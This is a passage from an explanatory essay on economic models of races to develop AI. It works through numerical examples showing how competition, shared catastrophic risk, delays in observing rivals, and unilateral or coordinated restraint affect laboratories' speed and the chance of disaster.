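In Polborn's model, each competitor chooses how much to restrict its technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology stronger, but loosening them past some unknown point triggers a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the competitors' strengths determine their chances of winning by the same formula as in the earlier contests, with a power m.

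A competitor with tighter restrictions than one of its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens them to match that rival, so in equilibrium everyone has the same restrictions. The competitor that values winning most relative to its fear of catastrophe determines how tight they can be, because if it would gain by loosening its restrictions further, the others have to follow.

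If two competitors each consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe when m is 3 and a 42 per cent chance when m is 30. A single developer with the same preferences would take no risk, because it would get the prize anyway. The two percentages are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every competitor drops all its restrictions, because a competitor cannot reduce the danger by keeping its own once its rivals have dropped theirs.

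Competitors may even race for a technology that they expect to make them worse off. Suppose ten firms are racing for a prize worth 100, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster that costs every firm 20, including any that stayed out. Each firm has a one in ten chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.5 × 20, or −5. If it drops out and the other nine continue with the same risk of disaster, its expected payoff is −10. It therefore stays in, although all ten firms would have been better off if none had started.

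*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds this pattern in a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm expects to gain if someone achieves AGI when there are few firms, but above a critical number, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

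In the ten-firm example, a firm's payoff is 5 higher if it races than if it drops out, and the difference would still be 5 if each firm lost 20,000 in the disaster instead of 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a model of when to deploy AGI. The risk of catastrophe is part of every competitor's payoff, but it cancels out when a competitor compares deploying with waiting, so a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone from deploying.

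This cancellation holds only if one firm's choice leaves the risk unchanged. If dropping out reduced the chance of disaster from 50 to 45 per cent, the firm's expected loss would fall from 10 to 9. The firm would still stay in the race, but it would drop out if a disaster caused it a loss of more than 100. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain a firm only to the extent that the firm's own conduct affects the risk, so one of three leading laboratories has more reason to hold back than one of a hundred small ones.

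### How much faster laboratories would go

The models so far give the chance of a disaster but not the speed of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates both for three AI laboratories during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the laboratory chooses how much goes to capability research. Danger comes both from using a powerful system and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. A year of safety research cuts both dangers by nearly two-thirds at every later stage. A slower laboratory learns more about safety before it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer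 there. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of learning more outweighs the added danger of the longer stay over most of the range.

The laboratories share the danger but compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of what is at stake for them. Arriving first improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

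Gan then asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the industry before a laboratory accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is almost the same as probability when the risk is small. The calculation for a racing laboratory is as follows:

1. A month's delay makes its future earnings worth 0.25 per cent less, because they arrive later.
2. It also lowers the laboratory's chance of winning the prize, which costs another 2.5 per cent. The total cost is 2.75 per cent.
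3. The delay makes all three laboratories safer, but the one that waits counts only its own third of that benefit. It therefore waits only if the full benefit is at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent.

A *common rule*, one limit that binds every laboratory, would slow all three together, so none would fall behind. Whoever set the rule would also count the full reduction in danger. A further month of delay would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the danger by only 0.25 per cent.

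The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the *hazard externality* (each laboratory's neglect of the danger it creates for the others), or both.

| What drives the laboratories | Safety gain needed for a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
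| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher if they race. The share of that gap due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

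The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so no single percentage can describe how much of the risk comes from competition for the prize. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the safety gain to justify any private loss, including the loss of its chance at the prize. If competition alone would add 2.5 percentage points to the required safety gain, it adds 7.5 for such a laboratory.

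The split between the contest and the externality also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second. The average falls to 44 per cent, so the externality then matters more.

Gan's inputs are judgements about a scenario, and he does not present them as estimates of actual risk. He took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model calculates how much slower the laboratories would go under a common rule if these assumptions were right. It is not evidence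 that a race would take 18 months, or that laboratories care this much about being first, because it assumes both.

The comparison changes under other assumptions, and sometimes the model no longer works. If the racing takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, laboratories would not choose the assumed research share, however strong the contest. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, going slowly would only prolong the exposure to danger, so even a common rule would not slow them.

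The 69-month pace is also the best common pace only for the laboratories. It leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would gain from earlier progress. It requires cutting capability research almost to nothing. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47 per cent.

The laboratories in Gan's model also trade some safety improvements for speed. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. In the model, immediate publication of all findings would slow the laboratories to the coordinated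 pace, while the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 would not slow them at all.

### Whether more rivals add to the danger

Gan's model suggests that fewer laboratories would be safer. In the model, two racing laboratories take nearly 28 months to finish and have a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With three laboratories, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Four or five finish in under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that when more firms divide them, a larger share goes to speed and less to safety.

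Polborn finds the opposite. In his model, two competitors are the worst case, as long as no competitor values winning more than it fears catastrophe. A slight advantage adds much less to a firm's chance of winning against nine rivals than against one. The catastrophe would be just as bad for the firm in either case, so it has less reason to take the risk when it has more rivals.

Adding competitors reduces the risk by less than Polborn's formula implies. If competitors consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 per cent with two competitors and 2.6 per cent with ten when m is 3, and 42 and 21 per cent when m is 30. But the formula ensures only that nobody gains from a small departure from the equilibrium, and with many rivals a competitor can gain from a large departure even when a small one doesn't help. Under Polborn's stricter condition,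 that nobody gains from loosening restrictions by any amount, the risk with ten competitors is about 3.4 per cent when m is 3 and 34 per cent when m is 30. Two competitors are still the worst case, but adding eight more reduces the risk only modestly when the contest is very decisive.

The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about where the danger arises. In Polborn's model, every competitor's technology becomes catastrophic at the same unknown point, so another firm with the same restrictions adds no danger. This fits the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because the physics was the same for every country. Rival AI systems differ in their design and training, so one could fail where another would not, and each new laboratory could add its own danger. Gan considers a version with this added danger. Individual laboratories may then slow down as their number grows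 beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that it can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago News reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then spend more on both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make disaster less likely when many firms are racing but more likely when few are.

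### Rushed protein structures

Researchers have observed too few races with a catastrophic shared hazard to test these models, but they can measure whether competition to be first lowers the quality of work. Hill and Stein did so in *Race to the Bottom*, their companion to the study of scooped scientists.

Hill and Stein again used the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also contains standard measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the protein and how well the proposed structure fits them. They used facts known before a project began to predict how important its protein would be. The more important proteins attracted more competing teams, which finished sooner but did lower-quality work.

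Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could also lower quality. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, large projects that determine many protein structures and put less emphasis on publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these groups' work should fall just as much on important proteins. The link between importance and low quality was weaker among them, which suggests that competition is part of the cause. The comparison is observational, though, and the groups may also differ from university laboratories in their methods and choice of proteins.

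Quality fell even though scooped papers keep most of their citations. This supports the models' assumption that competitors will give up quality for speed, and suggests that this can happen even when a race isn't winner-take-all.

It is much weaker evidence about how scientists would respond to a catastrophic risk. A poor structure can mislead other researchers, so some of the harm falls on people outside the race, as with a shared hazard. But another team can redo the work, and the scientist who rushed it is in no danger. People might be far more careful if a mistake could kill them, or hardly more careful if they expected a rival to make it anyway.

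## When mutual restraint can hold: danger, repetition and observation

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both hold back or both race, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Any racing, whether by one laboratory or both, brings a chance d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows each laboratory's expected payoff.

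| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 50 | 20(1 − d) |
| **You race** | 80(1 − d) | 50(1 − d) |

If both laboratories are holding back, one gains by racing only if 80(1 − d) is more than 50, so the danger d must be below 37.5 per cent. At a danger of 20 per cent, a lone racer expects 64, so the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 per cent, a lone racer expects only 40, and the game is a stag hunt.

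If your rival is already racing, racing too is better for you at any danger d below 100 per cent, because it raises your payoff from 20(1 − d) to 50(1 − d). So when the danger is above 37.5 per cent, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Let q be the chance that your rival will hold back. At a danger of 50 per cent, your expected payoff is 50q + 10(1 − q) if you hold back and 40q + 25(1 − q) if you race, so holding back is better only if q is above 60 per cent.

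Both thresholds depend on how much the winner takes. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, a lone racer expects 56(1 − d), so a racer gains nothing by breaking the restraint once d exceeds about 11 per cent. At a danger of 50 per cent, holding back is the better choice if the chance that your rival will also hold back is more than 12 per cent. But if the winner takes everything and a lone racer always wins, restraint can hold only if the danger exceeds 50 per cent.

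### Whether holding back alone reduces the danger

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a similar model of two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

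(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. With the numbers from the first example (x = 0.2, A = 100 and B = 0), it is 30. This agrees with the earlier threshold, because a danger of 37.5 per cent takes 30 from the lone racer's 80.

A country in the RAND model, like a firm in the ten-firm race described earlier, cannot reduce the danger by holding back alone, so it never gains by doing so. It could gain if each racer added a separate danger. Suppose that in the first example each racing laboratory has a separate chance d of causing the disaster. If your rival is racing, joining it gives you 50(1 − d)², while holding back gives you 20(1 − d). If d is above 60 per cent, you do better by holding back, even against a rival that races.

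In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that only the winner's conduct creates danger. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, and one that wins after pausing never does. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −C to each state, and C can exceed 1.

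Let q now be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. When the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the race is fairly decisive, their formulas reduce to two rules:

- If its rival pauses, a state also pauses once C reaches 5.2q − 1.
- If its rival races, a state pauses once C reaches 19.7q − 1.

These rules produce four "worlds", which depend on how far ahead the leader is. Roussel and colleagues call them Preemption (both race), Trust (a stag hunt), Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The table gives the values of C for each world.

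| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

A joint pause between equally matched competitors can hold only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning is much more willing to pause, because it will probably still win and its victory will then be safe. But a laggard can exploit this by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

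Roussel and colleagues also find that states pause more readily when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Their formula doesn't quite represent that doubt, because one state always wins in it. The quantity they call uncertainty reduces the advantage of a lead, as lower decisiveness would. Doubling it lowers the value of C at which equally matched states can sustain a joint pause from 1.6 to about 0.8.

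They argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters from researchers, an American executive order on AI safety from October 2023 and an international summit the following month. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The evidence shows concern, but it doesn't measure C, which represents how governments compare a catastrophe with losing to a rival.

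### Why repeated seasons help in a commons

As act65 argued, repeated seasons can sustain restraint in a fishery even when a single season is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two fishers each earn 3 a season if both hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, that fisher earns 5. Their *discount factor* is 0.9, which means they value income next season at 0.9 times the same income now. Each follows a *grim trigger* strategy, holding back until the other overfishes and then overfishing in every later season.

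1. If both always hold back, each expects 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
2. A fisher who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later season. The later seasons are worth 10 when they begin, so the total is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.

Cheating gains 2 in the first season and costs 18 afterwards, so restraint holds. It would hold for any discount factor above 0.5.

Depletion can deter a cheat even if nobody punishes him. Suppose his overfishing thins the stock, so he earns 5 in the first season, then 4, 3 and 2, and 1 in every season after that. Those earnings are worth about 19 to him today, still well below the 30 from restraint. The other fisher also sees his own catch shrink and can tell that something is wrong. Both effects are weaker in a large fishery, where one cheat among hundreds hardly affects the stock and his neighbours may blame a bad season.

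A developer that races in secret has no such problem, because each month of cheating brings it closer to winning.

### How a final victory weakens the threat

The fishers' threat loses its force if cheating can win outright and leave nobody able to punish the winner. Let two laboratories have the same payoffs as the fishers, 3, 5 and 1, with the same discount factor. Now suppose that one round of cheating wins the race with probability v, and that a victory is worth 100 in the next round. If the cheat doesn't win, its rival notices and both race from then on, which is worth 10 to each. The cheat expects

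5 + 0.9 × [100v + 10(1 − v)] = 14 + 81v

Restraint is still worth 30, so cheating is the better choice if 81v is more than 16, which means v is above about 0.20. If v is 0.3, cheating has an expected value of 38, even though the cheat will fail 70 per cent of the time and then face punishment for ever.

In an ordinary repeated game, enough patience can sustain cooperation because patient players care more about later punishment. Patience helps much less here because they also care more about a permanent victory. Suppose winning brings 10 in every later round, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. As the discount factor approaches 1, the highest v at which restraint holds rises only from 0.20 to 0.22.

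The *detection lag* is the time between one party breaking an agreement and the others finding out. In the calculation so far, it is one round. If the cheat can race for two rounds before its rival responds, restraint fails when the chance of winning in each round exceeds about 9 per cent. With three rounds, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. A longer lag gives the cheat more chances to win and delays its punishment.

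These figures assume that neither laboratory wins while both are racing, as if they held each other in check. Abraham and colleagues drop that assumption in a repeated version of their model. AGI arrives in any given round with a fixed probability h, however fast the countries go, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, the countries earn something in each round from ordinary progress in AI. If these earnings are the fishers' 3, 5 and 1, and the prize is again 100 to nothing, their condition for restraint under a grim trigger becomes

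2(1 − h)/h + c > 30h + 4(1 − h)

The left side is the benefit of restraint, which includes the better rounds before AGI arrives and the avoided harm from a dangerous AGI. The right side is what a country gains by cheating for one round. Restraint holds only while h is below about 18 per cent if c is 0, or about 36 per cent if c is 10. An agreement that works while AGI is far off may therefore collapse as AGI gets closer, even if the countries' payoffs stay the same.

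### Stopping while the rival watches

Competitors in a real race can change course at any moment. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier, the level of the more advanced firm, risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

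A firm whose rival has stopped will also stop if the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, is higher than the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. The *stopping threshold* is the point at which this becomes true for a firm that is level with its stopped rival.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this threshold if each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. The firms don't need a treaty or punishment, because either can end the race by stopping first.

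The race can still end very late. In one of their examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its product by 30 per cent a year and also wins customers from its rival. When the firms are level, the two effects together raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 per cent a year. The firms stop when it reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years, and by then the chance that the disaster has happened is 78 per cent. If each firm were sure of half the customers, both would stop after one year, when that chance is 22 per cent.

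Fudenberg and Koh also show that no equilibrium ends the race before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this example, that lower limit comes after about 1.9 years, when the chance of disaster is about 44 per cent. In the equilibrium they calculate for this case, both firms continue to the stopping threshold.

### When firms cannot see a rival stop

The argument depends on each firm seeing its rival stop. Suppose instead that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this case with a more dangerous technology, which has a constant hazard rate of 1 a year, or a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. Stopping together at once is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while racing until disaster is worth only 1.2 years of profits.

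Even so, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 years, because a firm that stopped first would almost certainly be destroyed before its rival noticed. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends the race, but not always promptly. Each firm wants the other to stop first because the last to stop gains a small lead. Shorter delays reduce this lead and the time the firms spend holding out for it.

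Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two years, a firm's options have these values, in years of current profits:

- Racing on is worth 1.2.
- Stopping first is worth 3.2 if the rival is rational and so stops when it hears the news. It is worth 0.7 if the rival never stops.
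- Stopping at the same moment as the rival is worth 10.
- Racing on until news arrives that the rival has stopped is worth 5.5, if it has in fact stopped.

A firm that stops first gains about 2.1 if its rival is rational and loses about 0.4 if the rival is not. Stopping first pays if the rival has at least a 17 per cent chance of being rational. If the firms plan to stop together, a similar comparison between stopping as planned and racing until confirmation gives a lower threshold of 9 per cent. These two thresholds separate three zones of trust.

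| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9 to 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster, since both are equilibria |
| Above 17% | They can stop at once, and the chance that both race for ever is limited (at most 4% when the chance of being rational is 50%) |

Faster news can make matters worse before it helps. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. When the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for confirmation would mean years of exposure to disaster. When the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, the risk of waiting is low enough that each firm waits for the other to stop, and both race until disaster. A firm will risk stopping first only when the delay is under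 seven months, because news then travels fast enough.

The levels of trust in this example are low partly because racing is so dangerous that a firm has little to lose by stopping. They are also low because the discount rate is 10 per cent, below the 25 per cent minimum that the model's assumptions require here. At 30 per cent, the same formulas give thresholds of 19 and 47 per cent, and faster news can still destroy restraint before restoring it.

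### Pacing instead of stopping

*Pacing*, a less drastic form of restraint than stopping for good, means deliberately developing a technology more slowly than one could. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to do this so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would pace themselves without a government making them do so.

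In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is danger only while the frontier is ahead of safety research. Both firms then risk losing all their future profits, and the risk may grow with the gap.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms compare these gains with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual risks. There are three regions:

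1. **Racing only.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They have no reason to restrain each other, even if the public would want them to.
2. **Racing and pacing.** Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. The firms are in a stag hunt.
3. **Pacing only.** Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even beside a rival that never does.

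If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 years of current profits to each firm, and racing together is worth 0.34. The firms can still get stuck racing. In one case Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a firm with a small lead would get slightly less by slowing down until its rival caught up than by continuing to race.

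Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to its speed gives up less growth. If safety research moves at 90 per cent of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger rises in proportion to the gap between the frontier and safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the two speeds are.

The threat that sustains restraint in a fishery can also sustain pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, and pacing is always worth at least as much to the firms as racing together, they can pace permanently by threatening to race forever after any breach.

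### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race in secret during the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated keeps its lead and earns more from it until a disaster occurs.

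The next table applies their formula to a constant hazard, with the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3 and time measured in years.

| Hazard rate when the frontier is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, since the firms prefer to race |
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |
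| 1 or more | Any lag |

The more dangerous the technology, the longer the lag firms can tolerate in observing each other's progress, because a firm that cheats must survive to benefit from its lead. When the danger is moderate, a lag of a few months is enough to undo an agreement both firms prefer. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

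In the pacing model, a shorter lag always helps because the firms already trust each other to act rationally and need to discover a breach, so faster news deters cheating. Faster news could do harm in *Racing to Ruin*, where the firms doubt each other and wait for proof that the rival has stopped, because it can encourage both to keep waiting. In practice, the same inspections might reveal both breaches and stops, and their effect would then depend on how much the firms trusted each other beforehand.

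The pacing model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until the firm deploys it. If a system can cause a disaster during testing or internal use, a firm that cheats by racing in secret endangers itself sooner. Cheating would presumably be less attractive to a firm that recognised this danger.

### What the restraint depends on

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the follower still earns profits, and neither contains a prize that ends the competition. In the dangerous example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops two years before its rival still earns about 61 per cent as much as it did when the firms were level. In the pacing model, a follower can also catch up, and a leader may wait for it.

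A winner-take-all prize would remove much of the reason to stop first. Suppose that in the two-year-delay example, the rival's lead let it take the whole market by the time it learned that the other firm had stopped. Stopping first would then be worth about 0.5 years of current profits instead of 3.2. That is less than the 1.2 from racing on, so even a firm that fully trusted its rival would not stop first. The firms could still agree to stop at the same moment, but each would have to believe that the other was stopping too.

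*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If a technology remains dangerous once it exists, stopping only keeps the risk from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then respond to how fast the hazard is growing rather than how high it is. By their rule, the firms in the example with the 78 per cent chance of disaster would never stop. Firms that face a severe permanent danger have less future income to protect, so a uniformly higher hazard makes them race for longer.

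All of these models assume that the parties agree on the danger. Suppose in the first example one laboratory puts the danger at 50 per cent and the other at 20. The optimist expects 64 from racing alone and 50 from restraint, so it races. If the pessimist foresees this, it races too, since holding back would not make it safer. Evidence that convinces only one side is therefore not enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

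The models also have only two parties. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping under perfect observation extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops prompts another to stop. The trust needed for restraint is harder to achieve with more rivals. In the first example, a laboratory had to be at least 60 per cent sure that its rival would hold back when the danger was 50 per cent. If the same threshold applied with five rivals, any one of which could spoil the agreement, being 90 per cent sure of each would not be enough, because the chance that all five would hold back is 59 per cent.

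## What restraint by only some of the parties achieves

Joint restraint is hard to arrange when each competitor has to trust several others. A single firm or a willing group can still hold back while the rest carry on. The others' response determines how much those who hold back lose and whether anyone is safer as a result.

### One party cuts its effort by a quarter

Suppose two equal parties are in equilibrium, and one commits to cutting its effort by a quarter. Its rival sees the cut and chooses its best reply.

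In the simple commons described earlier, where a − c and b are both 1, each user starts with an effort of 1/3 and a payoff of 1/9. If one user cuts back to 1/4, there are more fish left to catch, so the other user raises its effort to 3/8. Total effort falls from 0.667 to 0.625, because the other user's increase undoes half of the cut.

In a lottery contest for the 100-million-dollar patent, each firm starts by spending 25 million and expects a profit of 25 million. If one firm cuts its spending to 18.75 million, its rival has less to beat and trims its own budget slightly, to 24.6 million. The restrained firm's chance of winning falls from 50 to 43 per cent, which lowers its expected winnings by 6.7 million dollars. But it has saved 6.25 million, so its expected profit falls by only about 0.45 million.

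When the firm that spends the most always wins, two equal firms spend 50 million each on average and expect no profit. If one commits to spending 37.5 million and its rival sees this, the rival spends one dollar more, takes the patent and makes a profit of 62.5 million, while the restrained firm loses everything it spent. If the rival could not see the cut, it would keep choosing its budget at random, and the restrained firm would still break even on average.

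| Game | Restrainer's share of the catch, or chance of the prize | Change in restrainer's payoff | Change in rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 40% | −16% | +27% |
| Lottery contest | 43% | −2% | +29% |
| Highest effort always wins | 0% | From nothing to a loss of 37.5 million | From nothing to a gain of 62.5 million |

A party that restrains itself loses less in the lottery contest than in the fishery, because its rival has no reason to expand in response. In equilibrium, the last unit of effort adds nothing to a party's net payoff, so a modest cut does little harm unless the rival takes advantage of it. In the fishery, the restrained fisher would have lost only 6 per cent if the other had not expanded.

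Restraint is therefore futile in races where a small difference in effort decides who wins, but not in every race.

The loss of 2 per cent also depends on how much money is saved. A government that considers a weapon worth almost any sum gains little by spending less on it, and a company that has already paid for its computers saves little by leaving them idle. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to 517 billion dollars of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years.

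If the savings from holding back are negligible compared with the prize, the loss to the party that holds back is the fall in its chance of winning. The next table assumes that its rival is already working at full capacity and so cannot speed up.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after cutting effort by a quarter | Loss of expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 5 | 19% | 62% |
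| 10 | 5% | 89% |

A party that holds back in a lottery-like race now loses about as much as it would in the fishery, and the loss grows steeply as the race becomes more decisive. The pattern is less regular when effort is expensive. At a decisiveness of 2, two equal firms make no profit, so a firm that cuts its spending by a quarter has none to lose, even though its chance of winning falls to 39 per cent when the other firm responds optimally.

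### One careful laboratory out of three

These games leave out the danger that restraint is meant to reduce. Gan includes it in a model of three AI laboratories with illustrative numbers. He supposes that one laboratory cuts its capability research to a fixed share of its computing power while the other two respond as they like. When all three race, each devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

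| Share of computing power the restrained laboratory uses for capability research | Share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (the coordinated pace) | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A laboratory that adopts the coordinated pace alone achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would. Most of this comes from its own conduct. If its rivals stayed at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61 per cent, because Gan assumes that each laboratory creates a third of the danger. If the danger depended only on the fastest laboratory, the chance would fall only to about 71 per cent, even if the rivals slowed as much as they do here.

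When one laboratory slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Gan finds that when the laboratories are nearly level, the response depends on the size of the prize relative to what a laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. In his main example the prize is exactly three times that amount, so if one laboratory slowed down very slightly, the others would not change their speed.

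Gan's formulas also imply that if one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, it finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33 to about 1 per cent. Its payoff drops by only about a fifth, because it is more likely to survive and keeps the rest of its business. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. The milder cut, to 10 per cent of computing power, reduces the restrained laboratory's payoff by only 1 or 2 per cent.

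This loss is small because the contest in the model is not very decisive. If the winner could shut its rivals down, the restrained laboratory would lose all of its business.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries face the same problem when they try to protect the climate, because no world government can make them join a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how much they can achieve with voluntary treaties. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

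Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that one country cuts is worth $1 billion to each of the ten, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2 billion dollars. A country acting alone counts only its own benefit and cuts one unit. Treaty members count the benefit to every member, so each cuts three units if the treaty has three members and ten units if it has ten.

| Members | Total cuts | Each member's gain (billions) | Each outsider's gain (billions) |
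|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
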